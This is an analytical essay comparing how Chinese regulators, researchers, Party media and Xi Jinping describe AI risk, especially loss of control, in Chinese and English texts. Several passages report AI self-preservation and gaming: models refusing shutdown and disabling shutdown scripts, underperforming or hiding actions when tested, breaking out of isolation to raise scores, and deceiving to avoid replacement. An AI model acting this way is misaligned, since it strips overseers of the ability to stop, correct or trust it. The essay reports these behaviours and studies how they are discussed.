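In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 listed the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described this as a substantial treatment of frontier risks, but found that few of the technical remedies addressed them. TC260 did call for research on explaining how AI systems work and for sharing information about safety incidents. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual".

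The manual proposed countermeasures for both extreme risks. As Sheehan and Singer describe it, TC260 warned in 2025 that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that retrieve information from outside sources. It proposed, among other measures, keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. This would help only partly, since such systems can still retrieve what developers left out. For loss of control, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first and said that people should keep the final decision. Hong Yanqing, the professor who wrote a Chinese explainer of version 2.0, counted the discussion of extreme risks among that version's most important updates.

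By version 3.0 (2026), TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* was reporting incidents of unintended behaviour. A box describes models that refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 cites industry reports for all of these incidents and does not name the models. It concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. *Kekong* (controllable) can mean freedom from foreign suppliers in other Chinese texts, but here it means that people can stop the AI.

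TC260 also writes at length about cyberattacks. It warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons, and that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) might start an attack nobody asked for while pursuing a legitimate goal. Its general principles include researching shared rules for AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and acting promptly against dangers to human survival.

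In version 3.0, under the principle headed "preventing loss of control", TC260 asks for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping called for the last three in nearly the same words at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. TC260 may only be repeating a leader's formula, but if Xi meant it as an instruction, it should appear in a document like this one, which companies and regulators use.

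In the preface, TC260 worries that AI may exceed human "foresight and control" (预判和掌控). This wording also resembles a phrase from Zheng Nanning's WAIC speech, though TC260 could have picked it up elsewhere.

The same TC260 principles describe promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务), so TC260 hasn't put safety ahead of growth. Two pages after the box on models that refuse to shut down, TC260 lists another risk to AI *anquan*: "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

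### Whether the framework binds anyone

None of the three versions is binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster CCTV that version 3.0 was not mandatory but served as a benchmark that regulators might follow when supervising companies, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States.

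So far, little of the material on extreme risks has made it through that process. The first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, still focus on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. That autumn, TC260 released guidelines for AI emergencies, which *AI Safety in China #23* notes mention frontier risks only briefly.

There are at least three possible reasons. The government may care more about content, as the China Media Project argues. The standards may also lag behind the framework, since drafts of the 2025 standards date from 2024, before version 2.0. Or the reason may be practical, since an inspector can fairly easily check a chatbot's answers to 2,000 questions, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart at present. Version 3.0 has an appendix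 on managing the risks of agents. If TC260 turned it into a standard with compulsory tests for evasion of human oversight, the first explanation would be much less plausible.

Zhou Hui, a lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in an academic journal that a future superintelligence could threaten human survival, and that China's cabinet should have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems. He called this a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use. *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarises the essay, adds that Zhou saw no consensus among Chinese legal scholars that the country needed a comprehensive AI law. His proposal is more drastic than anything in the pledge, but he published it for Chinese readers and does not speak for any ministry.

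### Differences between the Chinese and English wording

TC260 publishes both editions of the framework, so it is responsible for the translation.

| Text | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge, 2024 | 安全 | "safety and security" |
| Title of the framework | 安全 | "Safety" |
| TC260's own name, on the cover of version 3.0 | 网络安全 | "Cybersecurity" |
| Version 3.0, heading for the third class of risks | 衍生 | "Secondary" |
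| Version 3.0, heading for the remedies for that class | 衍生 | "derivative" |

*Anquan* appears twice on the cover of version 3.0, as "safety" in the title and as "security" in the committee's name. Both translations are reasonable, though the English title suggests a narrower subject than the Chinese one. The choice of "safety" for the title could be deliberate, but Chinese state media haven't followed it consistently. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), an English report for foreign readers on the release of version 1.0, used "security".

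The last two rows involve the passage that matters most for catastrophic risk. TC260 puts the risk that AI escapes human control in its third class, together with AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. The Chinese term for this class, 衍生, means that the risks derive from something else. An English reader who sees "Secondary safety risks" in the table of contents may think that TC260 considers them less important, which the Chinese doesn't imply. The translation is probably just careless, because a later heading translates the same word as "derivative", and the contents page also misspells "management".

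The heading on loss of control (防范失控) means the same in both languages, so TC260 did not tone it down for either audience. But the number of times the phrase appears is a poor measure of how much the texts discuss AI escaping human control, because the phrase covers other risks too. The English edition of version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, uses "loss of control" for knowledge of weapons reaching the wrong people. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, *shikong* ("loss of control") can refer to a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts a whole fleet.

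The framework's introduction has also changed. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European standards office in China, records that the introduction to version 1.0 linked the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative. The preface to version 3.0 doesn't mention the initiative. But the text still calls for a global governance framework and provides 80-odd pages of English, so the omission doesn't show that TC260 has lost interest in foreign readers.

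News coverage of version 3.0 differed more from the framework than its two editions differ from each other. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Chinese announcement on Xinhua's website, mentions keeping AI "safe and controllable" (安全可控) but not loss of control or self-improving AI. 求是网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) is a repost of this text on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*.

A longer CCTV report, which China National Radio carried on its website 央广网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), is mostly about compliance. In it, an official from a CAC technical centre says China needs better routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another expert describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators do spot checks.

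*China Daily*'s English excerpts from the Wen interview discuss agents whose actions affect the physical world, but they don't mention loss of control either. If the CAC had wanted to impress foreigners with the warning, these excerpts would have been an easy place to include it. Anyone who opened the document in either language could read the passages about models that resist shutdown, but these reports did not draw attention to them, so the warning probably reached mainly specialists.

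*China Daily*'s English excerpts omit one subject from the Chinese interview, which 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In a question left out of the English, the interviewer brings up American technology executives who want companies to slow down AI development and who say that a Chinese lead would endanger US national security. The heading over this part of the Chinese text says that China has always given weight to both safety and development. The English excerpts end with a call for major countries to build mutual trust. Newspapers often cut interviews for length, so the omission may not have been deliberate, but English readers get the appeal for cooperation without the argument that preceded it in the Chinese.

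### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

On November 24, 2025, CAICT published a 58-page Chinese-language report on AI safety. ChinAI, which translated part of what appears to be the same report, lists its four authors' affiliations as CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. These affiliations put the report closer to official thinking than a professor's essay, though it is research and not policy.

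CAICT proposes ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. *AI Safety in China #24* reports the results:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe risks that current systems already show | High severity, high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Lower severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
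| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
| Low | For example, applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited or distant threat |

CAICT adds that loss of control calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking is more informative than TC260's longer and more alarming account, because an institution that ranks a risk has to say which risks come before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 50% estimate that an institution considers loss of control urgent. If an institution that considers it urgent has a 95% chance of mentioning it in a long report, and one that doesn't has an 80% chance, a mention raises the estimate only to 54%. If the first has a 10% chance of ranking the risk medium to low, and the second a 70%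 chance, that ranking lowers the estimate from 50% to about 13%.

CAICT's low ranking of loss of control depends on the forecast that it is unlikely to happen soon, which later evidence could undermine. Ten months after the ranking, TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts. If CAICT applied the same three criteria to that evidence, it might well rank the risk higher. If it still ranked the risk low, that would show that its ranking depended on something other than the forecast. One possible factor is that CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, which gives it some incentive to treat speculative dangers as distant.

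CAICT also studied a more immediate risk, the misuse of coding models. It tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and the former Zhipu AI, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. When people without expertise asked for attack code in plain language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real damage without any changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time. According to ChinAI, the report also cites criminal chatbots on the code-sharing site GitHub that can be installed in under five minutes, although another analysis found such tools technically unimpressive.

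The report doesn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed these risks in public. TC260 had also covered them in version 2.0 of its framework two months earlier. CAICT answers to the industry ministry and TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, and they evidently don't share a list of risks. A foreign reader who takes either as "China's view" of AI risk will miss some of what the other says.

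### The regulator's warning of September 2026

On September 10, 2026, Concordia AI published a newsletter headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". (AIxBio is shorthand for the dangers of combining AI and biology, such as help in making pathogens.) The headline must refer to something other than version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which TC260 released four days later. It is unclear which CAC text the headline refers to and whom the CAC was addressing.

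The answer would affect how much weight the warning deserves. Xi and President Trump were about to meet, so the warning could have been an easy diplomatic gesture. Concordia lists signals ahead of the China–US talks separately from the warning in the same newsletter, which is weak evidence that it did not see the warning as diplomacy. An instruction to Chinese developers or local regulators would be much stronger evidence of concern, because the CAC can stop a company from launching a model.

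The CAC had begun to discuss a wider range of AI risks in public. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua what the Party's third plenum meant for internet regulation. He promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's summary of the interview, these were meant to prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property.

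## What People's Daily and Qiushi print about superintelligence and AI competition

Few people outside the industry read TC260's framework. Officials and Party members are more likely to learn about AI from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, or *Qiushi*, its theory journal. Both often present AI as an industry in which China must lead. But in 2026 *People's Daily* also interviewed two professors who warned about losing control of AI, and one interview was blunter in Chinese than in the later English version.

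### One interview in two languages

On January 9, 2026, *People's Daily* printed an interview with Zeng Yi on page 7 under the headline *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Peng Fei, a staff commentator at the newspaper, asked the questions. China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", online on February 12 and in the next day's edition. Chinese readers got the interview first, though foreigners who know only the English version could easily think that Zeng was addressing them.

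*China Daily* removed Peng's questions and ran Zeng's answers together as an essay.

| Subject | Chinese, January | English, February |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed an October 2025 call to hold off on superintelligence | A large group of scientists and well-known people in politics and business | "Some scientists", including AI pioneers |
| Controlling a superintelligence | Even harder than understanding it | "Less controllable" |
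| Behaviour of current models | They deceive people to avoid being replaced, and hide misconduct when they notice a test | Cut |
| The core risk | Failed alignment and loss of control | Cut |
| Small errors in a superintelligence's goals | Could be catastrophic | Same |
| Safety | A "first principle" that nobody may delete or violate | "First priority" |
| Some developed countries | Have the accelerator "pressed to the floor" (Peng's words) | Cut |
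| Who must prevent reckless development | All sovereign states, especially developed countries with advanced technology | Countries with advanced AI |
| What haste could bring | A danger from which human society would never recover (万劫不复) | An "irreversible and perilous situation" |

Both versions include the warning about humanity's future, though neither mentions extinction. 万劫不复, literally "not recovering in ten thousand ages", is stronger than "irreversible", but an English reader would still understand the warning. The English headline is more of a warning than the Chinese one.

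The cuts to Zeng's reasoning matter more. The phrase "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) appears four times in the Chinese, twice in Zeng's answers and twice in Peng's questions, but never in the English. *China Daily* also cut Zeng's claims that the risks were systemic and went well beyond jobs, privacy and education, and that a superintelligence would inevitably learn from the bad behaviour recorded in online data. Without these claims and the findings on deceptive models, Zeng's question about a "super-malevolent" machine sounds more speculative than it does in Chinese.

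The English version also blames other countries less. The Chinese version assigns a special responsibility to "developed countries". Because China officially considers itself a developing country, readers would assume that this responsibility fell mainly on the United States and its allies. The English version instead refers to "countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly includes China. In September, *China Daily* similarly left the argument with American executives out of its excerpts from the Wen Yuheng interview.

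Both cuts could have ordinary editorial reasons. The editor's note describes the text as excerpts, and removing the questions also removed Peng's complaint and two of the four mentions of loss of control. Dropping the evidence is a common way to shorten an opinion piece. Whatever the reason, the cuts are hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing exaggerates its fear of AI to foreign audiences, because an editor with that aim would have kept the passage about models that lie to avoid being replaced.

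The interview has less authority than its place in *People's Daily* might suggest. The newspaper calls Peng 本报评论员, "this newspaper's commentator", which is also the label on the unsigned commentator articles that represent the Central Committee, but here Peng was a named journalist interviewing a professor. Peng even argued against worrying, pointing out that people had eventually adapted to every earlier technological revolution. Zeng answered that no earlier tool could have had a mind of its own. He ended his warning by endorsing government policy, namely the Global AI Governance Initiative and the official line of coordinating development and security.

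The interview does show that *People's Daily* considered the warning fit for officials to read, six months before Xi Jinping's first known public remarks about losing control of AI. The interview would have been better evidence for MIRI's memo than the 2024 one that MIRI quotes.

### Xue Lan on a stage "that must be avoided"

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who joined Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, gave *People's Daily* an interview at the end of July. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing, published it in English before planned US–China talks on AI safety. The interview was still aimed at a domestic audience.

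Xue sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control, and wider effects on society. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, and called loss of control the most concerning of the three. He said that people must keep ultimate control of AI systems, and that there was growing concern that frontier models "may already have entered a dangerous phase". He described AI that improves itself without human engineers, to a level nobody could predict. When the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, remarked that this would take people out of the loop, Xue replied that this stage "must be avoided".

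He reported that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause, but he did not call for one himself. When Yang asked him whether a pause could work, he moved on to AI self-improvement without answering.

These warnings take up a small part of the conversation. Pekingnology divides it into nine parts, and Xue discusses loss of control as a concern of his own in only two. Much of the rest is about China's role in the world. Xue said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and that there was little reason at present to expect more from the United States. Yang asked what global AI governance revealed about Chinese Communists, and the two recalled that Party members had taken an interest in the theory of relativity at Yan'an, their wartime base.

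Xue also said that Europeans and Americans are gloomier about AI because they remember how painful earlier industrial revolutions were, whereas the technologies behind them were already mature when they reached China. Yang suggested that China's collective memory was more of a fear of falling behind, and Xue agreed that this fear existed. That could help explain why the Party press writes more readily about AI as an opportunity, even when it publishes someone who is worried.

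Pekingnology does not give a page number for the interview. The Chinese title begins with 展开聊聊 ("Let's talk it through"), and Yang mentions an idea she came across "on the way here", so the interview may have been recorded for the newspaper's digital platforms. If so, it would be less authoritative than a printed article.

The newspaper's Overseas Edition, which is in Chinese but mainly for readers abroad, ran its own series on questions from the same Shanghai conference. In an interview published on July 22 (People's Daily, 2026), the expert Zhu Konglin called it a red line that AI must always serve people and never rule them. He mentioned fears of being replaced, unclear responsibility and a wider digital divide. Two days later, the journalist Wang Meihua worried that students who let AI do their thinking would lose the ability to think for themselves. These concerns, printed for readers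 abroad, were milder than Xue's.

### What the Party press says about competition

Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wrote the fullest of the articles on development. It ran on the theory page of *People's Daily* on March 11, 2026, during the annual legislative session. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. Miao now holds a senior post in the legislature's advisory body and carries more weight with economic officials than Zeng would, but his article is signed and doesn't commit anyone to its views.

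Miao described AI as a contest between companies and, even more, between countries. In the first of three parts, he listed China's advantages, such as open-source models, cheap renewable power and more than five million science and engineering graduates a year. The second part was about putting AI into factories and paying for it. He noted that four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, while the capital spending of leading Chinese AI firms had generally been around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2025. He wanted chips and software that were "autonomous and controllable", meaning free of foreign suppliers.

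The third part, roughly a third of the article, is about governance, but much of it is not about danger. Miao reassured readers about jobs by comparing AI to the car, which replaced coachmen with drivers. He also proposed "sandboxes" where companies could try out products with some rules suspended. Only one of the article's 16 main paragraphs is about preventing and controlling risk.

In that paragraph Miao repeated Xi's call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which TC260 later placed under the heading "preventing loss of control". Miao applied these measures to data leaks, discrimination, deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and the "infiltration" of values, a word that in Party language usually implies hostile ideas. He wanted companies to hold drills for attacks such as poisoned training data. He said AI was increasingly likely to cause "systemic risks", but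 he never mentioned loss of control or superintelligence. Officials who repeat Xi's formula may therefore not have the same danger in mind, even though they have adopted the wording.

In May 2026, *Qiushi* published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, titled 准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局 (roughly "Accurately grasping the frontiers and competitive landscape of AI"). Yu opened by linking AI to "winning strategic initiative" and national rejuvenation, then described three trends. The first was that AI was moving from "passive training" to "autonomous evolution" (自主进化).

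This sounds like what Xue thought must be avoided, but Yu presented it as good news. He said the leading models now took weeks instead of months to improve, so Chinese companies could often catch up on a key technology within one or two rounds. His evidence was about faster product cycles and bigger models, not AI systems redesigning themselves, so he and Xue may have been discussing different things. Still, a *Qiushi* reader would have learned to associate the phrase with China's chance to overtake.

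Yu discussed safety problems in two sentences at the end of his third trend. He called them impossible to ignore and gave the example of the AI agent OpenClaw, which had exposed unclear permissions, leaks of sensitive information, hidden instructions and tampered software, and had added to worries about jobs. He did not mention weapons of mass destruction there, although he had stressed that risk elsewhere. The passage is consistent with the medium-to-low priority that his institute had given loss of control six months earlier.

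*Qiushi*'s economics editors took a similar line in a survey they wrote with an industry research institute. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts China in the first tier of AI powers and at a "critical window". Because the editors helped write it, the survey is somewhat better evidence of the journal's own priorities than an outside contribution would be.

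*People's Daily* has published similar advice from at least one scientist who had written about catastrophe. Gao Wen co-wrote the 2021 paper on an "intelligence explosion" that foreign compilers like to quote. But his page 9 article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, explained Xi's thinking on AI to Party readers. What appears to be the Chinese text, on the website Laoyaoba, calls AI the strategic high ground of competition between great powers and says that whoever gets ahead in it will have more say in the world. Gao may have changed his mind since 2021, or he may have written what was expected of an article on the theory page.

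The newspaper's website is more openly hostile to American critics. People's Daily Online's *AI for Good*, from mid-2026, accuses some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI. It then quotes experts who want the two countries to cooperate, citing the agreement Xi and President Trump reached in May to start a government dialogue. Chinese speeches at the UN similarly combine complaints with offers to cooperate.

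The most prominent of these texts was on the front page of *People's Daily* on August 17, 2026. The China Media Project (2026) describes two matching columns below the masthead, arranged like a traditional verse couplet. The left column promised that AI in China would develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way. The right one was about helping poorer countries catch up, and quoted Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference on preventing "new historical injustices". Safety (安全) was one of three promised benefits, so readers were being reassured that the leadership had it under control. The front page has far more authority than page 7, so these columns are better evidence of the Party's public position than Zeng's interview.

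The Party press has long combined enthusiasm for AI with some caution. Jiang's *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives* describes an earlier *People's Daily* opinion article predicting that generative AI would drive a new industrial revolution. State media were also urging caution and regulation at the time.

### Scientists with few foreign listeners

Much of what Chinese scientists say about AI risk never appears in the Party press. Logogram's essay on Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo draws mostly on Chinese speeches and local websites. Its author considers it unlikely that such statements were meant to deceive foreigners. Even if they were, their main effect has been on Chinese opinion.

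Some scientists may still speak up mainly for their reputation. Logogram's rule of thumb is that this motive is likelier the more recent and less substantial a scientist's interest in the subject is. The rule gives rather different results for the three.

In 2015 Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote that there was no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that could surpass people and improve itself. He was hopeful about it, but admitted that nobody knew whether it would bring angels or devils. The timing counts in his favor, because few people could have gained much standing from the subject then. His record on substance is weaker. He signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. He has also called for putting as much into handling risks as into development, yet his academy has not produced much safety research.

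Zhou's public interest in safety is more recent, which counts against him, but he runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active safety research groups in China. He is known for the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of the two is a 45° line. Logogram finds that the laboratory does some of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It is less positive about the model Zhou presents as safe by design, whose training does not obviously differ from the usual methods.

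Zhang warned about unreliable neural networks before ChatGPT came out, and he has since spoken of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers. The audience for such a sales pitch would most likely be Chinese customers, so this motive has little to do with impressing foreigners.

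Logogram makes a good case that these warnings are part of a Chinese discussion, though its author chose three of the most vocal scientists.

### Counting warnings in the Party press

None of these articles shows how often the Party press warns about AI. Several researchers have counted related things.

MacroPolo's *AI Reigns and Blockchain Rises in Chinese State Media* (2021), by Matt Sheehan, counted references to "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in *People's Daily*, which rose from 11 in 2011 to 1,302 in 2020. The count did not separate praise from warnings. References to semiconductors fell in 2020, when American pressure on the industry was growing. Sheehan suggested that the Party press may have been playing the subject down because foreigners were watching, as he thought it had done with the industrial plan "Made in China 2025". If he was right, the newspaper's coverage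 cannot be treated as a private message to officials.

Two studies looked at tone on the *People's Daily* website, which publishes far more than the newspaper. Zeng, Chang and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (a different Zeng), studied 140,000 articles published from 2015 to 2018 on the website and on the social network WeChat. Coverage on both was strongly positive and mostly about the economy, although they had expected WeChat users to challenge the official view. Zhu and Zhong (2024), in *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics*, analysed 16,343 articles from the website and found that coverage mostly promoted AI until November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, then gradually shifted toward potential risks from December 2022 to February 2024. However, "potential risks" can include anything from fraud to extinction, and the study period ended before the Party's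 2024 plenum and the DeepSeek boom.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study by Van Noort that found almost no mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. The study looked at CGTN, which broadcasts to foreigners, so this is another case of China's foreign-facing media expressing less worry about AI than one would expect if their job were to fake concern.

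No published study appears to have counted how often *People's Daily* or *Qiushi* mention loss of control of AI compared with AI development. *People's Daily* would suit such a count well. Lingua Sinica, a China Media Project publication, points out that the paper's length has stayed fairly constant and its language is formal and repetitive, so changes in how often a term appears tend to be meaningful. The tools have also improved since 2021. According to Lingua Sinica, a journalist who used to work in Inner Mongolia launched PropagandaScope in early 2026 to track state media in real time.

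The count would need to work roughly like this:

1. Collect every article mainly about AI from the print edition of *People's Daily* and from *Qiushi* since 2023, leaving out the website and the Overseas Edition.
2. Search these for *shikong* and for related terms, including "superintelligence", "alignment", "autonomous evolution" and "beyond human control".
3. Have two people read each result independently and decide whether the author means AI that people cannot stop or correct.
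4. Record the page, the author's rank, the share of the article about the danger, and any remedy.
5. Do the same for *China Daily*, matching translations with their originals.

The third step is the hardest. Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of loss of control, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how much control they expect. For example, a robot that drops a box could qualify. The readers would need a written rule for what counts and would have to report how often they disagreed.

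The count also depends on whether one counts mentions or articles. Zeng's interview would count as four mentions but only one article, and a search for "loss of control" would miss its English version. Quotations of Xi should be counted separately because Party writers are expected to repeat what he says, and his first known reference to losing control of AI dates from July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

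A small sample wouldn't be enough. If 2% of the articles on AI discussed loss of control, a random sample of 500 would contain about 10, but chance could easily make that 5 or 15. The researchers couldn't then tell 2% from 3%, or reliably compare one year with the next. With about 1,300 articles a year, as in 2020, they could search all of them and read only the results.

The months before July 2026 would be the most informative. If warnings were already becoming more frequent then, editors were giving the subject more space without a public cue from Xi. If the increase came only afterwards, they were probably following him.

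## Xi Jinping's speeches to scientists and to foreign delegates in July 2026

Most comparisons between domestic and foreign-facing texts involve different speakers, so a difference may come from the speaker rather than the audience. In July 2026, Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI with both audiences. He addressed China's scientists in Beijing on July 8 and gave the keynote speech to foreign leaders and delegates at WAIC in Shanghai on July 17. This is the closest comparison available, but the Beijing speech covered all of science and technology, while the Shanghai speech was only about AI and had more room to discuss what could go wrong with it.

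### A warning missing from the January readout

Xi had already told the Politburo at a study session on January 30 that technology might get out of control. The session was about "future industries", and he listed the main ones as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G mobile networks. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, which had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority two months earlier.

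Xinhua published a summary the next day. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' translation of it, Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) but does not say which risks. On June 1 *Qiushi* (2026) printed the whole speech, known in English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). At the same point in the full Chinese text, he asks for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He then names three new types of risk: technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics, and misuse of data.

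The warning about technology getting out of control was a small part of the speech. Xi gave it in the last of five points, in a sentence about regulating new industries without stifling them. He spent much more time on companies, research and finance, and called for "extraordinary measures" against the "chokepoint" problems that hold Chinese industry back. Given the industries he listed, the warning could apply as easily to modified organisms as to robots.

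Still, the January text shows that a published summary can leave out a warning the leader gave, so silence in a summary is weaker evidence that leaders are not worried. In the earlier invented example, silence at a Party meeting lowered the estimated probability that leaders are worried from 50% to about 36%. If editors cut half of all such warnings from the summaries, a worried leadership would appear silent 75% of the time and an unworried one 95% of the time, and silence would lower the estimate only to about 44%. The summary of the April 2025 session on AI may also omit warnings.

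### July 8: a double-edged sword

About 4,300 people, mostly scientists and officials, attended the July 8 meeting in Beijing, which combined an awards ceremony with the assemblies of China's two national academies and its association for science and technology. A few foreign academy members and prize winners also attended. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full speech the next day. The People's Publishing House also issued it as a booklet, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). Chinese readers could therefore easily find Xi's exact words.

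Xi first brought up AI as an opportunity. He said that AI was flourishing and that China had to seize the moment and speed up its progress toward "high-level self-reliance" in science and technology. He listed AI first among the fields in which China should plan major projects.

Xi gave the warning in the last of his six points, on ethics and security, which takes up less than a tenth of the text. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident ("双刃剑"效应日益显现). He wanted science and technology to be 安全可控, which can be translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". He asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and for better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as he had in January. He also wanted better protection for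 key sites and facilities, which suggests he was thinking partly of laboratories and infrastructure.

Xi ended the point by telling his audience to take a full part in the global governance of science and technology, publicise Chinese proposals widely, and gain more say (话语权) in making international rules. So he presented the governance of risky technology to Chinese scientists partly as a way for China to gain influence. Foreigners usually have to infer this motive, but here Xi stated it directly. His concern about the risks may still be sincere, since a government that fears a technology also has reason to want a say in the rules.

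Xinhua's English account, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), keeps "security and controllability" and the monitoring, but omits the double-edged sword and all mention of global governance, including the request for more say. The Chinese news summary, which *Hubei Daily* printed on the same page as the speech, also omits the sword, so leaving it out of the English account may not have been meant to reassure foreigners. The Chinese summary does keep the instruction to publicise China's proposals, though without the phrase about having more say.

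| | July 8, to scientists | July 17, at WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese wording | "双刃剑"效应日益显现; 安全可控 | 始终处于人类控制之下; 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 |
| Official English | "Security and controllability"; no sword | "Always under human control"; "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| Place in the speech | Last of six points | Second of four points; closing remarks |
| Remedies | Laws, ethical standards, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
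| Source of technology | Self-reliance | Open source and sharing |
| Foreign restrictions | Not mentioned | Countries should not stretch the idea of national security |
| International rules | More say for China | A framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN |

### Wen Ping on people who defer to algorithms

On July 15, *Qiushi* published 让技术永远成为人的工具 (roughly, "Let technology always remain a human tool"), an essay under the pen name Wen Ping. It ends by quoting Xi's line about the double-edged sword. The rest does not depend on the speech, so Wen may have written most of it earlier.

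Wen Ping starts with three worries. People may give up their own judgment and accept whatever an algorithm predicts. Their work may shrink to labelling data and tuning processes for machines. They may also be unable to tell real text, pictures and video from fakes. Wen blames the first two on a habit of treating algorithms as the proper standard for decisions in business, society and government, and traces this habit to the Industrial Revolution and "Western instrumental rationalism", the tendency to judge everything by efficiency.

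The main argument against this comes from Marx. In Wen's account, Marx saw the machine as a product of human powers, made to extend people's abilities and free them from labour, so it should not come to rule them. Wen adds that a model, however complex, is still stored human labour and an extension of the human mind. A second argument comes from the classical Chinese distinction between *dao* (道), the way or purpose, and *qi* (器), the implement. An implement is useful when it serves a purpose, but it does harm if it takes the purpose's place.

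The "deeper danger", according to Wen, is that AI comes to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. This would reduce people to data points and society to a giant testing ground for algorithms. Wen proposes laws on data and algorithmic decisions, ethics reviews throughout a product's life, legal responsibility for companies, and public education about AI.

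In Wen's account, people lose control because they voluntarily hand over decisions, and the software could be working exactly as its makers intended. Wen doesn't mention superintelligence, models that deceive their testers, or systems that resist being switched off. The loss of control Wen describes could still be serious, even on a large scale, but most of the proposed remedies would do little about a model that hides its behaviour from inspectors.

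The essay is therefore good evidence that "technology must remain a tool" can mean something different from what AI safety researchers would assume. It is less certain how far the essay represents the leadership. The same issue contained an article by the journal's own commentator, *Win the Tough Battle to Build a Science and Technology Power* (2026), which also responded to the July 8 speech. It was about building a science and technology power, the subject that had taken up most of Xi's time.

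### July 17: human control and open source

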